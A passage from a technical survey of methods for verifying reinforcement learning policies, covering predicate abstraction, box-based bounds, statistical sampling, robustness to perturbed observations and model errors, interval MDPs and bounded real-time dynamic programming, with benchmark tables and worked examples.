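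*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) objects that the method needs a formal model and full access to the network, and that choosing predicates by hand adds a lot of work. The automated version removes the need to choose predicates by hand. The table shows its results when it starts with no predicates, under the same time and memory limits. Only some of the networks take the counters of failed moves into account.

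| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, counters ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, counters ignored | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks, counters ignored | safe, 8.1 h | no result | no result |
| 8-puzzle, counters ignored | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, counters used | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7 h |
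| 6 blocks, counters used | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | no result |
| 8 blocks, counters used | unsafe, 3 min | no result | no result |
| 8-puzzle, counters used | unsafe, 2.2 h | no result | no result |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

The program proved 14 of the 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, but none of its methods proved any policy safe. On 3 of the 6 unsafe policies, however, at least one nuXmv method found the violation faster than the program did. Most successful runs needed fewer than about 80 predicates, though the two safe 8-puzzle policies needed over 120.

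These checks ignore how likely each random outcome is, so a policy that fails once in a million runs counts as unsafe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, keep the probabilities and compute lower and upper bounds on the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state. The bounds apply to the worst starting state and the worst way of resolving any choices the model leaves open.

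On 16 of 32 test cases, the program narrowed the gap between the bounds to at most 0.05 within 12 hours. In ten of those 16, the risk was at least 0.95, so the policy was very unsafe. For one network with 64 neurons per layer and 4 blocks, the program placed the risk between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. On several of the unfinished cases, it had only narrowed the risk to between 0.1 and 1.

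General probabilistic model checkers solved only one case, which Storm completed in three minutes. To use these tools, Vinzent and colleagues had to write the network into the model as an extra component. COOL-MC does not need this step, so the comparison does not show how COOL-MC would have performed.

### MOSAIC: real-valued states and a few steps

MOSAIC, an earlier method from Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), handles the pendulum's real-valued states by grouping them into boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable. The environment is deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in the controller. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of being "sticky", meaning that the controller executed it twice.

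For each box, MOSAIC computes bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds show that the network picks the same action throughout the box, MOSAIC leaves the box whole. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. For each resulting piece, it computes one box that contains every state reachable by a normal step and another that contains every state reachable by a step with a fault.

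The result is an MDP whose states are boxes. The open choice in each state is which piece of the box the system is really in, and the random outcome is whether a fault occurs. PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure over all choices. For a starting state s in a box B,

P(failure within k steps from s) ≤ highest P(failure within k steps from B).

Suppose the pendulum fails with probability 0.2 from the left half of a box and never from the right half. The bound for the whole box is 0.2, which holds for every start in it but is too pessimistic for the right half. If MOSAIC splits the box into these halves, the right half gets a bound of 0. MOSAIC keeps splitting boxes whose bound exceeds the user's limit, and so produces a map of safe starting regions. Gross and Spieker contrast this purpose with their own, which is to check one policy on a model whose states are listed.

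Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on the pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, reaching a horizon of 7 steps in both tasks. After refinement, the pendulum's MDP had about 225,000 states and the cart's about 75,000. Verification took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart on a computer with 64 GB of memory. The bound was 0 for part of the pendulum's starting range, but an episode could last 1,000 steps during training, so this guarantee covers less than 1% of such an episode.

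The predicate method needs no time limit because its variables have finitely many values. Once every arrow leads to a group the program has already explored, the program has covered runs of any length. MOSAIC computes new boxes at every step, and each box may include states the pendulum cannot reach. These extra states lead to more extra states at the next step, so a longer horizon means more boxes and looser bounds.

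Bacci and Parker's follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers policies that choose their actions at random. It computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability within a group of states, and replaces the boxes with polyhedra, whose sides can slope. It still unfolds the model for a fixed number of steps.

### Sampling runs

Deep statistical model checking, which Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates the probability that a property holds by sampling runs instead of covering every state. Each run begins at a start state. The program queries the network for an action, uses the model to draw a random outcome, and repeats these two steps until the run ends. The estimate is the share of runs in which the property held. As with COOL-MC, the network can have any architecture. The variables can also be continuous,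 because the program deals only with the states it visits. MoGym used this kind of simulation to estimate how often a car reaches its destination.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the estimate from n independent runs. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, one needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of error of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network. If each run of the pendulum lasts 1,000 steps, the program makes about 18 million network queries but covers a horizon over a hundred times as long as MOSAIC's.

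Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about twice as many runs, but increasing precision by reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many, about 184 million.

Sampling can miss rare failures. If a policy crashes in one run out of 100,000, there is about an 83% chance that 18,445 runs will include no crash. An engineer who sees no crash in those runs can use a sharper formula, which applies only when no crashes are observed, to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about 0.00016. An exhaustive check or a predicate abstraction can prove that the probability is 0, but no number of successful runs can.

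The estimate also has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than its margin of 0.01. If an engineer tests 20 policies this way, one of the estimates may well be off by more than that, and the engineer will not know which. Repeating an exhaustive check adds no such risk.

Simulation also needs a probability for everything the model leaves open. If a property must hold from every starting angle, the program has to draw the angles from some distribution, and the resulting average can hide a small range of angles from which the pendulum always falls. MoGym's average over other components' choices has the same weakness. Properties without a time limit are also hard to check, because the program must stop each run at some point and a crash could happen later.

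### What the 2026 survey puts within reach

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field into methods that check single decisions and methods that check whole runs. Tools for single decisions are the most mature. They check whether the network picks an unsafe action for any input in a given region. For example, they can check whether a robot with an obstacle directly ahead would drive forward for any sensor reading within a given margin of error.

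Such a check needs no model of the environment, but someone has to know in advance which actions are unsafe. For the vehicle in the four-state example, the check could prove that the network never chooses "fast" at midway, but it could not determine how likely the vehicle is to crash. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up over a long run.

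The survey classifies tools by the type of network they accept, not by the number of neurons. Most accept ordinary layered networks, and several also accept convolutional ones, which are common in image processing. In tests on aircraft collision avoidance and control tasks such as spacecraft landing, tools that compute bounds on the network's outputs handled large numbers of queries better than exact solvers did.

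Some tools go further and map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling-based method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. For the spacecraft, the approximate methods took 12 to 85 seconds and covered about three quarters of the unsafe region.

Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs and name scalability as the main bottleneck. In the experiments above, predicate abstraction proved policies with two layers of 64 neurons safe, but only on some tasks and sometimes after more than 11 hours. MOSAIC handled three layers of 64 neurons for seven steps.

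The survey lists networks with memory and teams of agents as open problems. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are another, because many of these solvers rely on splitting each neuron's calculation into two simple cases, and a transformer's calculations do not split this way. Sampling still works for all of these policies because it needs only their outputs.

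## A checked policy given false observations or a wrong model

A passed check applies only to one policy that receives true observations in one model. In the four-state example, the learned policy meets a crash limit of 0.06 because it goes "short" at start and never reaches midway, where it would drive "fast". A faulty sensor could change the policy's choice at start, and an event missing from the model could put it at midway anyway.

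### How a false observation changes the chain

A small change in a network's input can change its action, so anyone who can tamper with a sensor may be able to steer the policy. Gross and colleagues used COOL-MC to study this in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022). Their attacker may want to change the probability of a particular event, not just lower the reward.

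An attack is a function δ that replaces the true observation of a state s with δ(s). It works like the faulty fuel gauge, except that the attacker picks the errors to do harm. The induced chain becomes

P_adv(s, s') = T(s, π(δ(s)), s').

If the checked probability is r without the attack and r_adv with it, the attack's impact on the property is

|r − r_adv|.

Suppose a false reading makes the vehicle's network choose "long" at start. The vehicle then reaches midway and drives "fast", which raises the crash probability from 0.05 to 0.10, an impact of 0.05. The old chain left out midway, so one cannot calculate r_adv from it, and the checker has to build a new chain for each attack.

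The 2022 study also tested a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network further on altered observations. Training against attacks on one input reduced their impact from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacks on every other input rose to 1. This is the largest possible value, and it means that the attack makes an impossible event certain or a certain event impossible.

### Three teams under attack

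*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to teams whose members act at the same time. In the first task, four machines must finish two jobs in the right order and within a budget, and each operation has a 10% chance of a delay. In the second, three trains must reach their destinations. The third is the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours share forks, and a run ends if two philosophers grab the same fork or one starves.

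The machine model has 10,331,493 states and about 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. With the trained policies fixed, the chain for finishing both jobs had 11,629 states, though checking it took 8,440 seconds.

The attack used each network's weights to find a harmful change of at most 0.1 per input, in every state the team reached. As a defence, the researchers placed a denoiser in front of each policy, a second network trained to recover the true observation. The attack changed five of the ten probabilities they checked:

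| Event | No attack | Attack | Impact | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do not finish the jobs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two machines work on the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Machines exhaust the budget | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains do not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers' run ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

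The attack makes the machines 25 times as likely to exhaust the budget, but an engineer who checked only whether they finish their jobs would consider it almost harmless.

Without an attack, the philosophers' chain has 7 states and 7 transitions, so each state has exactly one successor and the team repeats a fixed cycle. Under attack the run always ends, so at least one altered action must lead out of that cycle into states the original check never explored. The denoiser has the same effect even when nobody attacks. It solved the problem in the other four rows, but here it made the policy fail, so the deployed policy and its denoiser need to be checked together.

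### Checking every alteration within a bound

These figures apply to one way of choosing the alterations, and another attack might do more damage. To cover every attack that changes each input by at most α, the 2022 study used a permissive policy:

τ(s) = { π(o) : every input in o is within α of its true value in s }.

The policy is robust if neither the lowest nor the highest probability over these choices differs from r by more than a chosen tolerance.

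Such bounds could be loose for a faulty fuel gauge, but for properties without a time limit they are exact for an attacker, who can give the most harmful reading in every state. Remembering earlier states would not help the attacker, because one fixed choice per state already attains the highest probability.

Checking a policy against false observations requires extra queries and extra states. If seven whole-number inputs can each be off by one, the tool has to query the network for up to 3^7 = 2,187 observations per state. Solvers that bound the network's output over a region of inputs avoid the separate queries, but Marzari and colleagues warn that these bounds can be too coarse to prove or refute a property.

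*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts from the required performance and calculates how much observation error a policy can tolerate. Suppose a sensor fault makes the vehicle go "long" with probability q and "short" otherwise. The crash probability is then 0.05 + 0.05q, so the policy stays within a limit of 0.08 as long as q is at most 0.6. Kraske and colleagues find the largest tolerable error by bisection. They pick an error size, compute the worst case, and try a larger error if the policy passes or a smaller one if it fails. This works because allowing larger errors can never improve the worst case.

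Kraske and colleagues' method handles policies with finite memory, for which the chain consists of pairs of a state and a memory node. If the error can change during a run, the worst case can use a different error in each pair. This assumption is more pessimistic than a fixed sensor fault, but the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. With a fixed fault, the same error must apply in every memory node, and the computation can take exponential time. They report results on models with tens of thousands of states.

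An input can also be missing. The sepsis study removes one clinical feature at a time from the network's observations, rebuilds the chain and measures the change in the patient's survival probability.

### How errors in the model add up

Even with perfect observations, the transition probabilities in the model may be wrong. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. If "short" really leads to a crash with probability 0.051 instead of the model's 0.05, the distance is 0.001.

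Suppose this distance is at most ε in every state that the policy reaches in the model. Then the probability of any event decided within h steps is off by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^h.

The proof runs the model and the real system side by side, a technique called coupling.

1. Start both runs in the same state. The two distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − ε, so one can draw the next states jointly in such a way that they agree with at least that probability, while each run on its own still follows its own distribution.
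2. Repeat this for as long as the runs agree. They agree for all h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^h.
3. If they agree for all h steps, the event happens in both runs or in neither. The two probabilities can therefore differ by at most the probability that the runs separate.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for the more general case of models whose states match only approximately. They also show that the bound is tight. For instance, if a model omits a crash that happens with probability ε at every step, the true probability of a crash within h steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^h, but the check returns 0.

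With ε = 0.001 and h = 100, the bound is about 0.095. A policy with a checked crash probability of 0 could therefore still break a limit of 0.02. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.63. Keeping it below 0.01 over 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.0001. Confirming a single probability that precisely by sampling would take about 184 million observations.

Over the bridge policy's 20 yearly steps, the failure probability of 0.0355 could be off by about 0.02 if the error ε is 0.001 a year, and by 0.64 if ε is 0.05. Most of the deterioration rates in that model are invented, so nobody knows how large ε is.

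A better bound is available when most runs end early. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) limits the error in the probability of reaching a goal to ε times the sum of the probabilities that the run is still going at each step. Without a time limit, this sum is the average length of a run in the model. If runs last 20 steps on average, ε = 0.001 gives an error of at most 0.02, even if a few last hundreds of steps. The simulation lemma gives a similar bound for expected rewards, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a version that cannot be improved.

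### A push from start to midway

Suppose a closed road sometimes forces the vehicle from start to midway although the policy chose "short". If this happens with probability q, the crash probability is

(1 − q) · 0.05 + q · 0.10 = 0.05 + 0.05q.

The total variation distance at start is q. In the model, every run under "short" lasts one step, so the bound based on run length gives a crash probability of at most 0.05 + q. With a limit of 0.06, this bound guarantees safety only for q up to 0.01, but the vehicle's actual crash probability stays within the limit for q up to 0.2.

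The bound is so cautious because it uses no information about midway and so must assume that a crash there is certain. An engineer who also checks the policy from midway can replace that assumption with the actual crash probability of 0.10, but the checker must then explore midway, which the original check avoided.

The simplest way to do this is to add initial states. COOL-MC's documentation shows how to repeat a check over a range of starting positions with one command. If the engineer makes every state in the model an initial state, the chain includes them all, but the policy still leaves only one action in each. Taxi's chain would grow from 252 states to all 8,576, while Collision Avoidance's would grow only slightly because it already contains nearly all the states in its model.

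Each initial state has its own result. To combine the results, the engineer can add the disturbance to the model as a random outcome, but this requires an estimate of how often it happens. If nobody can estimate that, the model can treat the disturbance as a choice made by the environment. Storm then returns the worst case, which may involve a push at the worst moment in every run. If a disturbance can happen anywhere, both versions can add many states back to the model, since each new state can lead to others.

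### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An interval MDP gives a range for each uncertain transition probability. For a fixed policy, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the evaluation as the worst return over all the transition probabilities in a given set. For the probability of a crash, the equation becomes

x(s) = max over p in U(s) of [ Σ over s' of p(s') · x(s') ],

where U(s) contains the distributions allowed in state s under the policy's action. The maximum is over what the environment might do, since the policy has already fixed the action. If "short" leads to a crash with a probability between 0.03 and 0.07 and otherwise to goal, the worst case is 0.07. Storm supports interval MDPs, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial.

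Probability ranges do not necessarily add states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses intervals to compute a shield, because a shield based on a wrong model inherits that model's errors. The paper builds the intervals from recorded data and keeps the probability of every transition missing from the model at exactly 0. The reachable states therefore stay the same, and only the equations become harder to solve. But such a model also rules out the push to midway, however wide its other intervals are.

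*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example that does allow new transitions. Every probability may shift by up to 0.05, so 0.5 becomes 0.45 to 0.55, and a river's water quality, which would otherwise fall only to "normal", may now fall to "low". The same tolerance doubles the vehicle's worst crash probability under "short" to 0.10. The checker also has to explore midway, because a transition to it may now have a probability of up to 0.05.

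The width of the ranges has to be justified with data, and a single range of ±0.01 takes 18,445 observations at 95% confidence. If 1,000 such ranges must all be correct, a standard calculation that divides the 5% chance of error among them gives about 53,000 observations for each. Fixing the policy reduces the data needed, because the actions it never takes don't have to be sampled.

Treating every range separately also wastes information. In Frozen Lake, every cell is equally slippery, so a slip in one cell is evidence about all the others. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) estimate such shared quantities from all the data together and obtain much tighter ranges than they would by estimating each range separately.

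Whether a probability range includes 0 can matter more than its width. In Crazy Climber, even a tiny chance of a collision at each step makes a collision certain eventually, so a range from 0 to 0.001 for that chance leaves open whether the probability of an eventual collision is 0 or 1. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend standard checking methods to interval models and a broad class of temporal specifications in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. They find that how these methods apply depends sharply on the structure of the intervals, and they also derive guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

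Other work starts without a known model. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses sampled steps to learn a certificate that a fixed policy reaches its goal with probability 1. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) seeks a guarantee that a given policy stays safe with a chosen probability over a fixed number of steps. In both cases the guarantee itself holds only with high probability, because it rests on samples.

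Engineers can also monitor the deployed system for signs that the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests this on Markov chains whose models contain deliberately distorted probabilities, and on grid worlds with wind that the model omits. The wind changes how likely each move is but doesn't make any new moves possible. A push to midway would be easier to detect, because observing one transition that is impossible in the model proves the model wrong, but the monitor would detect it only after the vehicle had reached midway.

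### Retraining

Further training changes the network and produces a new policy, so the old check no longer applies. Suppose engineers retrain the vehicle with a higher penalty for crashes. It learns to go "long" at start, but training stops before it has corrected its choice at midway, where it still drives "fast". Its crash probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10, even though each run now begins with the more cautious action.

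The usual remedy is to rebuild and recheck the chain after each update. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead calculates in advance how far the network's weights can move. It starts with a safe policy and a list of actions that can lead directly to an unsafe state, then finds a range for each weight such that every network within these ranges picks a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

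In experiments on two grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, this method kept the policy safe on the original task while it learned a new one. Policies trained with a common method that only penalises large changes to important weights sometimes lost the safe behaviour. The guarantee covers only the original task and assumes that the deployed policy always takes its highest-scored action. The bounds are looser for deeper networks, which leaves less room for new learning.

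SafeAdapt's safety condition covers states that the policy never reaches, so it does not depend on which states a check left out. But under this condition, an action is unsafe if the next state has any chance of being unsafe. At midway both "careful" and "fast" can cause a crash, so no policy for the vehicle meets the condition. No policy meets it in the slippery version of Frozen Lake that COOL-MC checked either, because every move from cell 6 can end in a hole. For specifications that allow a small risk, such as a crash probability of at most 0.02, the retrained policy needs a new probabilistic check.

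## Learning that guides the search but still bounds every policy

A check of one policy goes out of date when engineers retrain that policy. A program can instead use learning only to choose which part of the model to examine next, and allow for both the best and the worst case in every part it has not examined. Its answer covers all policies, including those trained later.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues developed such a method for MDPs in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) and built it into PRISM. They adapted it from bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), a planning algorithm.

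### A lower and an upper bound for every action

For each state-action pair, the program stores a lower bound L(s, a) and an upper bound U(s, a) on the probability of reaching the target states. Brázdil and colleagues describe the search for the highest probability and note that the search for the lowest is symmetric. The search for the lowest crash probability works as follows.

1. Set every L to 0 and every U to 1, except that both are 1 at crash and both are 0 at goal.
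2. Simulate a run from the initial state. In each state, take the action with the smallest L, breaking ties at random, and draw the next state from the model's probabilities. Stop at goal or crash.
3. Go back along the run from its end to its beginning. For each pair on it, set L(s, a) = Σ over s' of [ T(s, a, s') · L(s') ], and do the same for U. Here L(s') and U(s') are the smallest values of L and U over the actions in s'.
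4. Stop if U − L at the initial state is below ε. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The program generates a state only when a run or an update needs it, so on many models it can finish without building the whole state space. It updates the states of a run in reverse order, so information from the end of the run reaches the initial state in a single pass.

The action with the smallest lower bound might be the safest. Following it either confirms that it is safe, which brings the upper bound down, or raises its lower bound until another action looks better. When the program searches for the highest probability, it instead follows the action with the largest upper bound.

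The bounds are always valid because they start out valid and an average of lower bounds cannot exceed the same average of the true values. The random draws affect which states the program visits, but not whether the bounds are valid.

### The lowest crash probability of the vehicle

In the four-state example, the search might go like this:

| Run | Actions taken | Crash probability after "short" | Crash probability after "long" | Lowest crash probability from start |
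|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | short | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 2 | long, fast | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 3 | long, careful | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first run determines the value of "short" whether or not it ends in a crash, because the update uses the model's probabilities, not the run's outcome. Midway is still unexplored, so the crash probability from there could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest crash probability from start lies between 0 and 0.05. Two more runs narrow that range to exactly 0.01.

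After the first run, the program has explored the same three states as the check of the learned policy. That check returned 0.05, which is exact for the policy but doesn't show whether another policy would do better. The bounds of 0 and 0.05 still allow for a better policy, and exploring midway determines whether one exists.

The two methods can also be combined. The crash probability of any one policy is an upper bound on the lowest crash probability, so an engineer who has already checked a policy can begin the search with U = 0.05 at start. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, explicitly allows initial bounds from earlier computations.

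An engineer with a specification can often stop the search early. The first run is enough to show that some policy keeps the crash probability within 0.06. To show that every policy stays within a limit, the program searches for the highest crash probability and can stop once its upper bound on that probability falls to the limit.

This search explored all four states, so it saved no work. On larger models, it can leave states unexplored for two reasons. One is that it can rule out an action early. If "long" crashed immediately with probability 0.06 and otherwise led to midway, one update would raise the lower bound on its crash probability to 0.06. That is above the known 0.05 for "short", so the search could stop without exploring the states beyond midway, however many there were.

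The other is that some states are too unlikely to matter. Suppose "short" led with probability one in ten million to a region with a million states. Whatever happened in that region could change the answer by at most 0.0000001, so a search with ε = 0.000001 would not need to explore it.

### A reliable reason to stop

The upper bound also fixed a weakness in ordinary probabilistic model checking. According to Brázdil and colleagues, until about a decade ago the value iteration in popular model checkers computed only lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop. A common rule was to stop when the values hardly changed between iterations.

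Stopping value iteration when its changes become small can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a parked vehicle might crash with probability 0.0000001 each minute, reach its goal with the same probability, and otherwise stay where it is. The probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. But value iteration starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000001 in the first iteration, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.000001 would stop there and return almost 0.

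With two bounds, the gap after that iteration is still nearly 1, so the program continues. Shrinking the gap to 0.000001 would take about 69 million iterations, because each one multiplies it by 1 − 0.0000002. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper, notes that value iteration can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case. Value iteration is still often faster than general-purpose solvers for linear programming, an exact method that takes polynomial time.

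### Loops that hold up the upper bound

Some models contain loops that prevent the bounds from meeting. Suppose the vehicle has an extra action at midway, "back", which always returns it to start, and the program must find the highest probability of reaching goal. The true probability is 0.99, which the vehicle achieves by choosing "long" and then "careful".

The upper bound for "long" equals the upper bound of midway, because "long" always leads there. Likewise, the upper bound for "back" equals the upper bound of start. Both begin at 1, so each keeps the other at 1 forever. The program always follows the action with the largest upper bound, so after it has tried the other actions, it goes back and forth between the two states and the run never ends.

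The states start and midway, with the actions "long" and "back", form an end component. This is a set of states and actions where, using only these actions, the agent can get from any state to any other and never leaves the set. The agent can therefore stay there forever.

Collapsing the component into a single state fixes this. The collapse is correct because the agent can move to any state in the component with certainty before it leaves, so all of them have the same value. The merged state keeps only the actions that can lead out, here "short", "careful" and "fast". Their probabilities of reaching goal are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90, so the upper bound falls to 0.99. A component's value is 1 if it contains a target state, and 0 if it contains none and no action leads out.

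Other methods collapse end components before the search begins, which requires exploring the whole model. Brázdil and colleagues collapse them during the search. When a run exceeds a set number of steps, the program interrupts it, then finds and collapses any end components made up entirely of explored states. Because all their states have been explored, these are also end components of the full model.

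Once the loops are gone, the gap closes with probability 1. If it did not, some of the states that the program keeps visiting would share the largest remaining gap. These states contain no end component, so there is at least one of them, s, where every action can lead to a state with a smaller gap. The gap at s is an average of the gaps at its successors, so it would be below the largest gap, which is a contradiction.

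The lowest crash probability is 0 when "back" is available, because the vehicle can drive between start and midway forever without crashing. This is correct for the question asked, but an engineer who also wants the vehicle to arrive has to include that in the specification.

### Savings on four benchmarks

Brázdil and colleagues compared their program with PRISM's fastest engine on three models of network protocols and a fourth model, mer, which they checked with a time limit. They tested three ways of choosing the next state in a run: at random with the model's probabilities, by the widest gap between the bounds, and by taking each possible successor in turn. The times below are in seconds, averaged over 20 runs.

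| Model | States in full model | PRISM | Random successor | Widest gap | Each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf, smallest | 3,001,911 | 129.9 | 7.40 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| zeroconf, largest | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan, smallest | 345,000 | 7.35 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| wlan, largest | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| firewire, largest | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
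| mer, q = 0.0001 | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 | 4.42 |
| mer, q = 0.9999 | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.84 | 6.79 |

On average, the program visited about a thousandth of the states. In wlan, the full model grew more than fourteenfold but the search took no longer, so the added states apparently did not affect the answer.

An optimal policy can reach only hundreds of states in these models, so checking that policy alone would explore even fewer states than the guided search, which typically visited thousands. The difference is roughly the extra exploration needed to find the optimal policy and rule out every other one.

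The two rows for mer differ only in a probability q, but choosing successors at random takes six times as long when q is 0.0001, because some states that matter for the answer become so unlikely that simulated runs seldom reach them. The other two rules can deliberately send a run to such a state. The bounds remain valid because the program weights them by the true probabilities when it updates them.

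Brázdil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the benefit depends heavily on a model's structure, so four benchmarks with large savings are not representative of all models. For several families of models, the speed-up is several orders of magnitude or even unlimited, but for others the program has to explore effectively the whole model. Collision Avoidance, from the COOL-MC benchmarks, looks like a poor candidate because its obstacles move at random and can reach almost any arrangement with a probability too large to ignore.

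### Later methods for known models

Other researchers have extended guided exploration to long-run average rewards, to systems with continuous time or continuous states, and to games between two opposing players. One extension computes a "core", a set of states that the system is very unlikely to leave under any policy. An engineer can compute a core once and then check several properties on it, with a known limit on the error. The tool PET implements the method efficiently and took part in the 2019, 2020 and 2023 rounds of QComp, a comparison of quantitative model checkers.

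Klauck (2022) adapted two other heuristic search algorithms to general MDPs. The adapted algorithms compute the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a target as well as expected total rewards, with or without a bound.

Much of the other recent work speeds up the calculation but keeps the whole model in memory. Optimistic value iteration updates only the lower bounds, guesses upper bounds slightly above them, and checks whether the guess is valid. This is often fast, but it can't direct a search like BRTDP's, which needs valid upper bounds from the first run. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) belongs to the same group and assumes a finite model with known probabilities.

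### When the probabilities are unknown

Brázdil and colleagues also described a variant for systems that the program can only simulate. The program has access to the current state and the available actions but not the transition probabilities, so it can't calculate the weighted averages in step 3.

The variant builds on delayed Q-learning (DQL). Each time a run takes action a in state s, the program records the bounds of the next state. After m visits, it averages the m recorded upper bounds. If the average is more than 2ε' below U(s, a), it sets U(s, a) to the average plus a safety margin of ε'. It updates the lower bound the same way, with the signs reversed.

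The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program stops with valid bounds that lie within ε of each other. Otherwise, the bounds may be wrong, and the output won't show it. If the model is known, the bounds are always valid.

The number of visits needed before each update is

m = ln( 6·|S|·|A|·(1 + |S|·|A|/ε') / δ ) / (2ε'²),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the vehicle, with 4 states, 4 actions, ε' = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is about 75,000, and that buys a single attempt to update one pair. The 2014 paper tested only the version for known models.

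The 2024 version also gives new proofs of the guarantee, because Brázdil and colleagues found that one of their original lemmas was false and that its proof treated dependent events as independent. The original paper on delayed Q-learning contains a similar error.

The program also needs a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a coin flipped repeatedly. Heads, like a collision in Crazy Climber, is certain to happen eventually if it is possible, but no finite run of tails can show whether it is possible.

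DQL reportedly needs an astronomical number of samples even for toy examples, so most later methods estimate the transition probabilities instead. They sample the system, calculate a range for each probability, solve the resulting interval MDP, and repeat with more samples if the bounds are too far apart.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, most published versions of this loop have invalid correctness proofs. A 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time if the engineer fixes the number of samples in advance. But here the program keeps computing new intervals until one is narrow enough, and every round adds another chance of error. One earlier method avoided the problem by giving each round a smaller share of the permitted error, but this widens the intervals, so the program needs more samples.

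Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences instead. These provide a new interval after each sample, and with probability 1 − δ every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however long the sampling continues. The program can therefore stop after any sample. It also doesn't have to rebuild an interval model of the whole system after each round, so it can use bounds to direct its runs, as BRTDP does. On average, it needed a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. In the main setting, the program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

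An engineer can stop sooner if the only question is whether some policy exceeds a required probability p. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses Q-learning that samples the action with the highest upper confidence bound. The program returns "yes" once some action's lower bound exceeds p and "no" once every action's upper bound is below p. It may never stop if the true value is exactly p.

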